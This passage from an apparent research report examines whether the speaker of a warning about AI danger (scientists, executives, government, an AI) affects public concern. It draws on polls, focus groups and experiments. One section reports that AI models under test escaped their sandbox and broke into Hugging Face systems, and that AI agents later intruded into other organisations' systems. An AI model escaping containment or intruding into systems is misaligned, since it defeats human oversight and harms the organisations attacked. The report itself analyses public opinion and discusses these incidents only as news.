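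Indirect effect = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points

The 0.5 comes from a randomized comparison, but the 0.4 is only a correlation. People who were already afraid of AI may find any warning about it credible, which would produce the same correlation even if credibility had no influence on fear. The 0.2 points would then not reflect a real effect. To test this, researchers would have to change credibility without changing anything else about the speaker, which is hard.

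The list has no measure of policy support, so the data can't show whether any speaker made people want more regulation.

Zhang published the raw data in June 2026 to accompany a manuscript, and anyone can analyze them. The manuscript does not seem to be out yet, and the dataset's page contains no averages or effects for any of the six speakers.

The AI speaker would be especially interesting because there is so little to compare it with. Someone who distrusts AI might ignore its warning or take it as an admission that AI is dangerous. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* offers a loose comparison. In its two online experiments, with a total of 599 residents of China, participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI, and trust rose further when the two agreed. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level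 warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. But the AI was not warning about a danger that AI itself posed, and greater trust in the government's disaster warnings does not mean that a government warning about AI would cause more fear.

### The missing experiment on catastrophe

No public experiment seems to have randomly attributed the same warning about extinction or loss of control to scientists, executives, officials or advocacy groups, though the search for this report could have missed one. Polling companies don't publish everything they test, and researchers can hide parts of a registration. Bottan and Preuss's entry, for example, includes a notice that some information is not public.

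Existing studies vary something other than the speaker. In a study of existential-risk narratives, which Huber described for the University of Zurich, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues showed over 10,000 participants different accounts of AI. They found that people remained alert to AI's present harms even after apocalyptic warnings, contrary to what critics of such warnings had feared. It would be useful to know whether this result depends on who gives the warning, since someone who suspects AI companies of using talk of extinction as a distraction might react differently to an executive.

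Bottan and Preuss registered an experiment for 1,500 people on a different danger, AI's effect on jobs and inequality. Participants watch one of three educational videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. Later, half of them read that economists believe AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centers, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. The other half read nothing. If the text changes people's views on taxing capital, the cause could be the claim itself or the authority of economists. A third group that read the same claim from an AI company would separate the two.

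In the registration for *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants think about one aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, before they divide the money and rate policies. This is related to the idea that people ask whether "people like me" are worried about AI, but the experiment doesn't compare speakers, so it can't show whether a speaker who resembles the participants would be more persuasive.

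The speaker is harder to separate from the words when the message is that experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two pre-registered experiments on consensus messages about beneficial uses of AI. Telling people about a scientific consensus made them perceive more agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favorable beliefs and more hope, and indirectly with more support for AI research. Because the message is about what scientists believe, attributing the consensus to executives would change the claim. A researcher could still test the effect of the speaker by varying whether a journalist, an official or a company reports the scientific consensus.

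The 2023 extinction statement raises the same difficulty. The long list of scientists and executives who signed it may make it more persuasive, so a participant who sees one name gets a different message from one who sees the list. An experiment would have to show every participant a single speaker, which would test whose signature persuades people, or show everyone the full list and vary only who presents it. The second design would be closer to what happens when a news site or a campaign group passes the statement on.

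The research firm Engagious came closest to running such a test with famous names. In July 2026, it told focus groups that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about catastrophic risks, but it did not randomly assign the speakers. For the next round, it replaced the three names with an account of a real incident.

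## Message tests in which the speaker and the words change together

The account of the incident worked better than the executives' warnings. In July, the warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei were "fairly convincing to liberals" but not to conservatives, according to Engagious. In August, the new script had "a sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped treating catastrophic risks as fearmongering. Engagious changed both the speakers and the content between rounds, so comparing the rounds can't show how much either mattered. The results therefore don't establish that AI executives are poor messengers, even for conservatives.

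When the speaker and the words change together, either could explain a difference in the outcome. Statisticians call this problem confounding. It is common in research on AI warnings because researchers usually test messages as they find them, each with its own author.

### An incident in place of three executives

Engagious ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The scripts covered several dangers, but the part with the executives was about catastrophic ones, in which people use AI to cause mass harm or control others, or AI itself threatens humans.

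A week before the first round, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face had reported the break-in the week before that disclosure, without knowing which model was responsible. Most participants had not heard about the incident before the session, and many were horrified.

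Engagious made other changes too. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The news changed as well, as Fortune (2026) reported new details of the incident on 29 July, the last day of the first round. This probably mattered least, since so few participants knew the story.

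The incident probably helped, given how strongly participants reacted to it. The executives' effect is much less clear. Their warnings may have raised concern a little, and the incident may have raised it more. Or the executives may have put conservatives off, in which case deleting their names would have improved the script. To find out, Engagious would have needed to randomly assign participants to four scripts: one with the executives, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. It would also have needed many more people than fit into a few focus groups. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so nobody can calculate how large the "sizable" effect was.

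The difference between liberals and conservatives is also weak evidence about the speakers, because the two groups already differ in how much they worry about AI. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. Conservatives in the focus groups may have rejected the claim regardless of who made it. The script also named all three executives together, so a participant who trusted Musk and disliked Altman had no way to show it.

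The speakers may not have mattered much for policy support. In the first round, participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. So these policies don't necessarily lose support when a speaker fails to make people worry about catastrophe.

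People might respond differently to the July script today, because both rounds took place before the executives called for a slowdown in September. That call followed several intrusions by AI agents into other organizations' systems, as Hendrix notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Outside the laboratory, too, the executives' warnings now come alongside real incidents.

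### Does a professor on a trusted channel work best?

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, ran ten surveys on AI and human extinction. Each had 50 American or Dutch participants, who answered the same questions before and after watching or reading one media item. The items included videos featuring Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking, and articles from Vox and The Washington Post.

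For the main question, participants ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers counted a participant's awareness as raised if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Otto reports in *Paper Summary* (2023) that awareness rose by this measure in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

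The test had no control group, and anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is likely to name AI when asked about extinction a minute later. This effect would inflate the results for all ten items, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

Chance matters more. If every item had truly raised awareness in 40% of people, the standard error for each survey would have been:

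√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

With ten surveys, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 21 points between the highest and lowest results. The actual gap was 38 points, so the items probably differed, but by less than the raw gap.

The CNN segment did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on Otto's post, suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus, another commenter, pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Most of the nearly six-minute CNN segment, from 1:20 onwards, was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and Kraus thought that Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the result. That is possible, but the CNBC item was an article, and videos did better than articles on average. The comparison is therefore some evidence against Miller's explanation, but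 it doesn't establish that Barrat's delivery made the difference.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a follow-up in April 2023, testing seven new items on 50 Americans each. This time it also asked about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives approximate average increases and the share of participants who trusted the outlet.

| Item | Speaker or subject | Trusted the outlet | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern |
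|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | How to stop AI going rogue | Over 80% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | Stuart Russell | Over 80% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | Gary Marcus | Over 80% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time | Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 80% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | An AI "godfather" | 55% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | White House response | 62% | 8 | 0.7 |

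The Observatory later concluded that a leading AI professor on a channel people trust seems to work best. The concern ratings give this some support. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, tied for the largest increase, and both Fox items came last.

But The Economist matched Russell without a professor as its headline speaker, and it had the highest share of people whose awareness rose, at 52%. The estimates of extinction risk fit the claim even less well. The largest rise followed a Time article by Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who isn't a professor, while one of the two smallest followed a Time article co-written by Yampolskiy, a professor. Because both articles appeared in Time, trust in the magazine cannot explain the difference. Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development, and this far more drastic message may have mattered more than who wrote it.

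The Fox article quoted an AI "godfather", the usual nickname for pioneers such as Hinton, so it paired an eminent scientist with a less trusted channel. Its poor result may be due to the channel or to a less alarming article, and the two can't be separated because no other outlet carried the same interview. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, which is a different kind of message.

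Length is another possible explanation. Across both rounds, longer articles tended to raise awareness in more people, and videos showed a slight trend in the same direction. One exception was the Washington Post article, which was about as long as the one in Salon but did much worse, and worse than trust in the newspaper would have predicted. The researchers asked for more data on both length and trust.

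The link between trust and effect may also depend on who took part. Peter Wildeford warned in the comments on Otto's post that participants on Prolific, the platform the Observatory used, are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people are less likely to trust Fox News. The Fox News article might have been the most persuasive of the seven among the channel's regular viewers.

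Researchers could test the claim about professors properly by recording Russell and an unknown presenter reading the same script, and showing each recording under a CNN or a Fox logo. Those four versions would separate the effect of the professor from the effect of the channel.

The results are also old. In December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any item, and in April 2023 about 12% did. The figure for the US public was 24% in later surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory and 34% in its newest update. Since more people already have the idea, the same items would probably raise awareness in fewer people today.

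### Random assignment of whole texts

The Observatory's surveys had no control group, but even a randomized experiment can confound the speaker with the words. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values
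- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence and served as the baseline

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Two thirds of respondents were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. Before and after the reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

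The readings had no statistically significant effect, though agreement shifted slightly towards concern. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. Field concludes that the effectiveness of the arguments "varied slightly", with "expert-backed perspectives" getting a better reception than alarmist scenarios or media pieces.

The passages differed in subject, argument, tone and age as well as speaker, so what looks like a speaker effect may have other causes. Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable, but not the texts. Researchers can interpret a difference between groups as the effect of "the difference in treatment conditions", as the research network EGAP puts it in *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. In Field's survey, that difference includes everything that distinguishes Russell's passage from Aschenbrenner's.

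It isn't clear whether participants knew who wrote their passage. Field calls Russell a "highly esteemed expert" when explaining the choice of passage, but doesn't say whether the passages carried their authors' names. If they didn't, most participants could have reacted only to the words.

Some of the written comments suggest that the arguments mattered. One participant complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and another compared its reasoning to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's. But Field had asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, so participants who had dismissed it because of its author might still have answered with a technical objection.

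The lack of a significant effect is also weak evidence. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. If more skeptics quit during one passage than another, the remaining groups were not comparable. At the start, 77% already agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left little room for a warning to raise that number.

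A cleaner test would use only Russell's passage and name him as its author for a random half of the participants. That would require no deception, and any difference beyond chance would come from the name. It would still show only how AI experts react, many of whom have met Russell or read his textbook. Members of the public may know nothing about him beyond what they read in the survey.

### Quotations without names

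Researchers can also leave out the speakers' names. The Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them unattributed quotations by five prominent people in random order (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The table gives the results for American voters.

| Author, hidden from participants | What the quotation says | Agree | Disagree |
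|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | Not stated |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and installs a powerful elite | 44% | Not stated |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape and build the most AI infrastructure | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist | AI may be the best thing civilization has created | 32% | 31% |

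Only Hawley's quotation is a warning, and the danger it describes is to workers, liberty and American ideals. None of the five quotations mentions extinction or loss of control.

Toscano and Stone write that voters "agree with Pope Leo", but the participants were not told who had said it. Unless they recognized a quotation, they could judge only its content. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how persuasive Leo is as a speaker on AI. It may have more to do with how uncontroversial his sentence is, since few people would object to moral discernment. Andreessen, by contrast, makes a sweeping claim about the history of civilization and adds that developing AI is a moral obligation.

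The choice of quotation matters as much as the choice of person. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and if Toscano and Stone had quoted it, his score could have been quite different. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. If senators mostly talk about jobs and scientists mostly about extinction, senators will look like better messengers even if nobody cares who is speaking.

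An advantage of leaving out the names is that it provides a baseline for measuring their effect. Suppose a random half of the participants had seen the authors' names. In the next table, the first column of numbers is real and the rest are invented.

| Quotation | Agree, no name | Agree, with name (invented) | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo | 60% | 64% | +4 |
| Altman | 38% | 33% | −5 |
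| Difference | 22 | 31 | 9 |

A pollster who showed only the named versions would find a 31-point gap and might attribute all of it to the pope's authority. Testing the same messages without names would show that 22 of those points came from the words.

Names could have a large effect here, because many participants had no firm view of the words and might well be influenced by who said them. For Altman's quotation, 38% agreed, 18% disagreed and 44% did neither. In the Verasight poll on publicly owned AI stock, support was 5 points lower in the group that saw Sanders's name, though that difference could have been due to chance.

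Even with a named arm, the 9 points in the example would not show that the pope is generally a more effective speaker than Altman, because each name appears only with its own quotation. The pope's name might help a sentence about morality but not one about scientific progress. A direct comparison needs words that either person could plausibly have written, preferably words both have endorsed.

A name also changes what people believe about the rest of the message. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that when researchers change one detail of a scenario, participants often revise their beliefs about other details. For example, participants told that an imaginary country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is. Someone who learns that Hawley wrote the warning about a "rich and powerful elite" also learns that it came from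 a Republican, and may form a different idea of which elite he means. This is no problem for a campaign deciding whether to put Hawley in an advertisement, because real viewers would draw the same conclusions. But it would be wrong to treat the result as the effect of senators, or of Republicans, in general.

Elsewhere in the same survey, Toscano and Stone varied the speaker and the message independently. They described a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Each participant saw one random combination and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates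 in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but not in the others. The experiment tested policy positions attached to a party label, so it doesn't show how people respond to a warning. The same design would work for warnings if a scientist and an AI executive replaced the two parties.

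## Trust in scientists, AI companies and government

A scientist's warning about AI could easily be no more persuasive than the same warning from an AI company, even though Americans trust scientists much more. Pollsters mostly ask whom people want in charge of AI, which is different from asking whom they would believe about a danger. People may also believe a warning from someone they distrust if they think that person had a reason to keep quiet.

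### Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed US adults about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each round had between 1,538 and 1,716 participants, none of whom read a warning. They rated the scientists on 13 items from 1 to 5. The table gives the latest averages for five items, and a higher number is always more favorable.

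| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists scored significantly lower than both other groups across all 13 items. Walter and colleagues attribute this to prudence, one of five factors into which they sort the items, and specifically to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. The item on unintended consequences did get the lowest score of all. But in 2025, AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). In 2024, the gap was larger on unintended consequences.

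A low score for prudence could make an AI scientist's warning more believable, because people who think AI science tends to go wrong in unforeseen ways already partly agree with it. But a low score for trustworthiness should make the warning less believable. The fairly high score for competence suggests that people think AI scientists know their subject, whatever they think of the scientists' motives.

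These ratings also make the label "scientist" ambiguous. The energy-use experiment by Brodeur and colleagues credited its figures to "a scientist" without naming a field, so participants may have pictured somebody they trusted more than an AI researcher. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction risk, are AI scientists, so a study that names one of them might get a different result from a study that attributes the same words to an anonymous scientist.

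Political ideology only weakly predicts trust in AI scientists. In 2025, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general. The gap for climate scientists in 2023 was 1.32 points. To test whether trust in AI scientists changes the response to a warning, researchers will have to ask respondents about that trust directly, because party and ideology are poor substitutes.

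### Few people want companies or the government in charge

The AI company Anthropic (2026) published the largest of the recent polls, a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% said independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result, which ranks its own industry last.

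Trust in AI companies may have fallen over the years. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, technology companies other than Facebook ranked in the same group as scientific organizations, just behind the US military. However, the survey measured trust to develop and manage AI in the public's interest, and few people then had a company like OpenAI in mind.

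Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

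Overall confidence in government changed only modestly, but Democrats replaced Republicans as the more skeptical party. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
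|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the change in views of the government. "The government" therefore becomes a different speaker when the administration changes. If an experiment in 2024 had found that Democrats responded well to government warnings about AI, there would have been no good reason to expect the same result in 2026.

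Trust in the leaders of AI companies is lower still. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after the executives had called for a slowdown, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot.

In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. If 74% distrust the leaders and 73% are concerned, the two groups must overlap:

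74% + 73% − 100% = 47%

At least 47% of Americans distrust AI leaders but share a worry that several of those leaders have voiced. This shows that people can distrust the leaders without dismissing the danger. It doesn't show that the leaders persuaded anybody, since people may have got the worry from scientists, news reports or films.

Few of these questions measure whether people would believe a speaker. Someone might not want Sam Altman to decide how society uses AI but still think he knows when a model is dangerous. Someone else might want independent experts to decide because they are independent, yet doubt that they know what happens inside AI companies. Brodeur and colleagues' baseline question about trust in information from different sources comes closer, but it covered scientists and the media, not AI companies or government.

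### Trust and attitudes without a speaker

Other researchers have studied whether trust in an institution is related to people's views about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* draws on a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Its measure of perceived risk combined human extinction with harm to the participant, to people in the US and to future generations. The policies in the survey included slowing AI development and banning AI that is smarter than humans.

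In a regression that held the other kinds of trust constant, each additional standard deviation (SD) of trust in government was associated with 0.23 SD more support for a slowdown. Each additional SD of trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 SD less support, and each additional SD of trust in AI technology with 0.37 SD less.

It would be easy to conclude that people who trust the government are keener on a slowdown than people who don't. They are not. Those who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI technology (0.39), and both of these go with less support. Ignoring the demographic controls, which make little difference here, one can add up the direct and indirect links to get the simple correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown:

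0.23 + 0.50 × (−0.27) + 0.39 × (−0.37) ≈ −0.05

The overall correlation between trust in government and support for an AI slowdown is practically zero. Trust in government predicts more support only when trust in AI companies and AI technology is held constant. A campaign aimed at people with high trust in government would also reach many people who trust the companies and see less need for a slowdown.

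The measure of trust in government is also unusual because two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks regulation would work has a reason to favor it. When the researchers used only the question about trust itself, the estimate fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

*How can social trust systems reduce the public's AI risk perception?* used 2023 survey data from China and found that trust in scientists was more strongly linked to lower perceived AI risk than trust in government was. But people who trusted engineers, or their friends and relatives, saw AI as riskier. The abstract doesn't specify which dangers the survey asked about.

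The link between trust in science and lower perceived risk may not exist in the US. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by their general attitude to science as an institution. The share who considered AI very or extremely risky for society did not fall steadily as regard for science rose. It was 52.9% among people with low regard, 44.4% in the middle group and 48.4% among people with high regard.

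Support for AI research rose with regard for science, from 50.2% in the lowest group to 74.9% in the highest. Part of the link exists because the measure of regard for science includes the belief that science and technology benefit society. However, Americans with a high regard for science are about as likely as other people to consider AI risky.

### Why these correlations don't predict reactions to a warning

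None of these surveys included a warning or varied the speaker. They only compared people who trust an institution with people who don't, and the Chinese result shows how misleading that comparison can be. Suppose that people who trust scientists believe what scientists say about AI, and that most of what they have heard so far is reassuring. They would then see AI as less risky than other people do, as the survey found. Yet if a scientist warned them, their concern might rise the most. A researcher who looked only at the survey would have predicted that trust in scientists makes people hard to alarm.

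The same is true of trust in AI companies. People who trust the companies are less supportive of a slowdown, perhaps because they expect the companies to behave responsibly. But if the head of one of those companies said the industry could not manage the danger alone, they would have more reason to change their minds than people who distrust the companies.

Causation may also run the other way, with people who become frightened of AI losing trust in the companies that build it. Or a third factor could influence both. For example, people who are optimistic about technology in general may trust its makers more and worry less. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using a survey taken at a single point in time.

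### How to test whether trust matters

To find out whether trust changes how people respond to a speaker, researchers need to measure trust first, then randomly assign the speaker, and then check whether the speaker effect is larger for people with more trust. For a warning from either a scientist or an AI executive, they could use this regression:

Concern = a + b × Scientist + c × Trust + d × (Scientist × Trust) + error

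"Scientist" equals 1 if the participant saw the scientist's name and 0 for the executive's. "Trust" is the participant's earlier rating of scientists, say from 0 to 10. The coefficient c describes how trust relates to concern among people who heard from the executive. The one that answers the question is d, the interaction, because the speaker effect for a person with a given level of trust is:

Speaker effect = b + d × Trust

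In an invented example, b is −5, d is 1, and concern runs from 0 to 100. The scientist produces 3 points more concern than the executive among people who rate their trust in scientists at 8, and 3 points less among those who rate it at 2. If the average rating is 5, the average speaker effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the speaker made no difference.

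Adjusting for trust would not reveal this pattern. A regression that includes trust but not its interaction with the speaker estimates a single speaker effect for everybody, which in the example would still be zero. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for trust in this way, so they didn't test whether people who trust scientists respond more strongly to their warnings.

A study with two speakers needs to measure trust in both. Someone who trusts scientists and AI executives equally has little reason to prefer one to the other, even if they trust both highly. People who trust one institution also tend to trust others, so a question about scientists alone would partly measure how trusting a person is in general. Researchers can account for this by including a separate interaction between speaker and trust in executives.

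If participants rate their trust in scientists just before reading a warning from a scientist, they may be more likely to judge the warning by that trust. Asking about trust in a separate survey a week or two earlier would reduce this risk, but it costs more and some people would drop out in between.

Even if the speaker effect clearly varies with trust, the cause could be something correlated with trust, such as education. Researchers can test whether the effect also varies with education, but they can't rule out every such explanation. Someone who already scores 95 on the concern scale also can't move much higher, whoever gives the warning. In the US data from 2023, people with little trust in AI companies saw AI as more dangerous to begin with, so a small speaker effect in that group might only mean that they were already near the top of the scale.

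Estimates of how trust in the speaker changes a warning's effect are scarce. Brodeur and colleagues and Zhang both measured trust beforehand, but neither study seems to have published such an estimate. The closest evidence from another subject is the immigration experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which a president's identity added to the message's effect only among his own party's supporters. Party loyalty is a kind of trust, but it may work differently from trust in a scientist or a company.

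### How a distrusted speaker can persuade

People can judge a warning by estimating how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities determines how much the warning should change their belief in the danger. They need not consider whether they dislike the speaker in general.

The arithmetic uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Take an invented listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular danger from AI is real. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. After a warning:

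New odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance if it is not)

If the listener thinks a scientist would be three times as likely to warn about a real danger as about an imaginary one, the new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. A warning from an executive with the same ratio would have the same effect. The next table adds executives with other motives.

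| How the listener sees the speaker | Chance of a warning if danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who reports honestly | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Executive who reports honestly | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Executive who wants publicity | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Executive who hides bad news | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |

The executive who wants publicity would warn almost as often if there were no real danger, so the warning is weak evidence and raises the listener's belief only from 20% to 23%. The secretive executive is no more honest, but is so reluctant to admit problems that a warning is strong evidence of danger. This executive persuades the listener more than the scientist does.

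People might well tell a pollster that they had no trust at all in either of these two executives, yet they would react to the two very differently. A figure like Quinnipiac's 74% therefore can't predict how people would receive a warning from an AI company, because it combines people who think the leaders exaggerate with people who think the leaders cover things up.

Focus groups that Engagious ran in July 2026 give some reason to doubt that trust in the speaker determines a warning's effect. The executives' warnings worked better on liberals, although in Pew's survey earlier that year Democrats had less confidence in AI companies than Republicans did. If trust in the companies had been the main influence, the warnings should have worked less well on liberals. Liberals' greater worry about AI may explain the result.

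The calculation also applies to warnings from several executives at once. If three honest speakers each had a ratio of 3 and reached their conclusions independently, the odds would rise to 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a probability of 87%. A listener who thinks the second and third executives are copying the first should stay at 43%. When Musk, Altman and Hassabis took less than a day to endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown, some people may have counted four warnings and others one.

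People don't do this calculation in their heads, and they may reject a warning from a person they dislike without considering why that person gave it. The calculation also treats the warning as a claim without evidence. If the text contains evidence that readers find convincing in itself, the speaker's motives matter less. That could be one reason the scientist and the news article had such similar effects in the energy experiment, where both versions gave the same specific figures.

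### Admission or advertisement?

An AI executive's warning should be especially persuasive if people see it as contrary to the executive's interests. Courts often give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker, because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. But people may instead see the warning as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to transform or destroy the world, which could attract investors.

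Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) includes both the view that AI CEOs' warnings are self-interested and the view that they are sincere, though it mostly discusses warnings about job losses and social disruption, not extinction. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called such warnings "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, head of the consultancy Teneo, said some executives argue the warnings reflect genuine concern.

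Rivals also accuse AI companies of using warnings as marketing. In April 2026, Amodei repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis" shortly after Anthropic had unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). But Altman also has an interest, because he competes with Amodei for customers and investors, and he has issued bleak warnings himself.

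Whether a warning goes against a company's interest depends on who is listening. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028, and frightening the public makes that more likely. But the same warning may appeal to investors and large business customers, and it supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. A warning can therefore reduce a company's support among voters while helping it raise money. People who notice only the first effect will draw the opposite conclusion about the company's motive from people who notice only the second.

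The public seems willing to believe that AI companies have mixed motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans said the companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power for themselves, and 71% said they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% gave both answers. That question was about promoting AI, and pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people think the executives' warnings are sincere.

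Executives' behavior could help show whether they believe their own warnings. Those seeking publicity would probably issue warnings before funding rounds and product launches, while sincere executives would be more likely to do so after alarming test results. Internal documents could show whether they describe the danger to colleagues in the same terms as they do in public. Supporting rules that cost their own company more than its competitors would also suggest sincerity, but supporting rules that mainly burden smaller rivals would be consistent with either motive.

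A warning's persuasiveness depends on what the audience believes about the speaker's motive, and an experiment could test that directly. Every participant would read the same warning from the same AI company executive. One randomly chosen group would also read that the company stood to lose revenue from the slowdown the executive proposed. Another would read that the company was raising money from investors at the time, and a third would get no extra information. Both added facts would have to be true, which limits the choice of executives and dates.

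If people reason about motives, the warning should raise concern most in the group that read about lost revenue and least in the group that read about fundraising. The third group's answers would then show what people assume when nobody mentions a motive. If they resembled the fundraising group's answers, people would probably be treating executives' warnings as advertisements by default, and a scientist giving the same warning would be more persuasive. If they resembled the lost-revenue group's answers, the executive might be at least as persuasive as the scientist.

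## What the studies could and could not detect

A survey experiment can easily miss a real speaker effect. If both the effect and the sample are small, chance differences between the groups can hide the effect, and the researchers report that the speaker made no significant difference. To interpret that result, readers need to know how large speaker effects usually are and how large one must be for the study to detect it.

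### Speaker effects on other subjects

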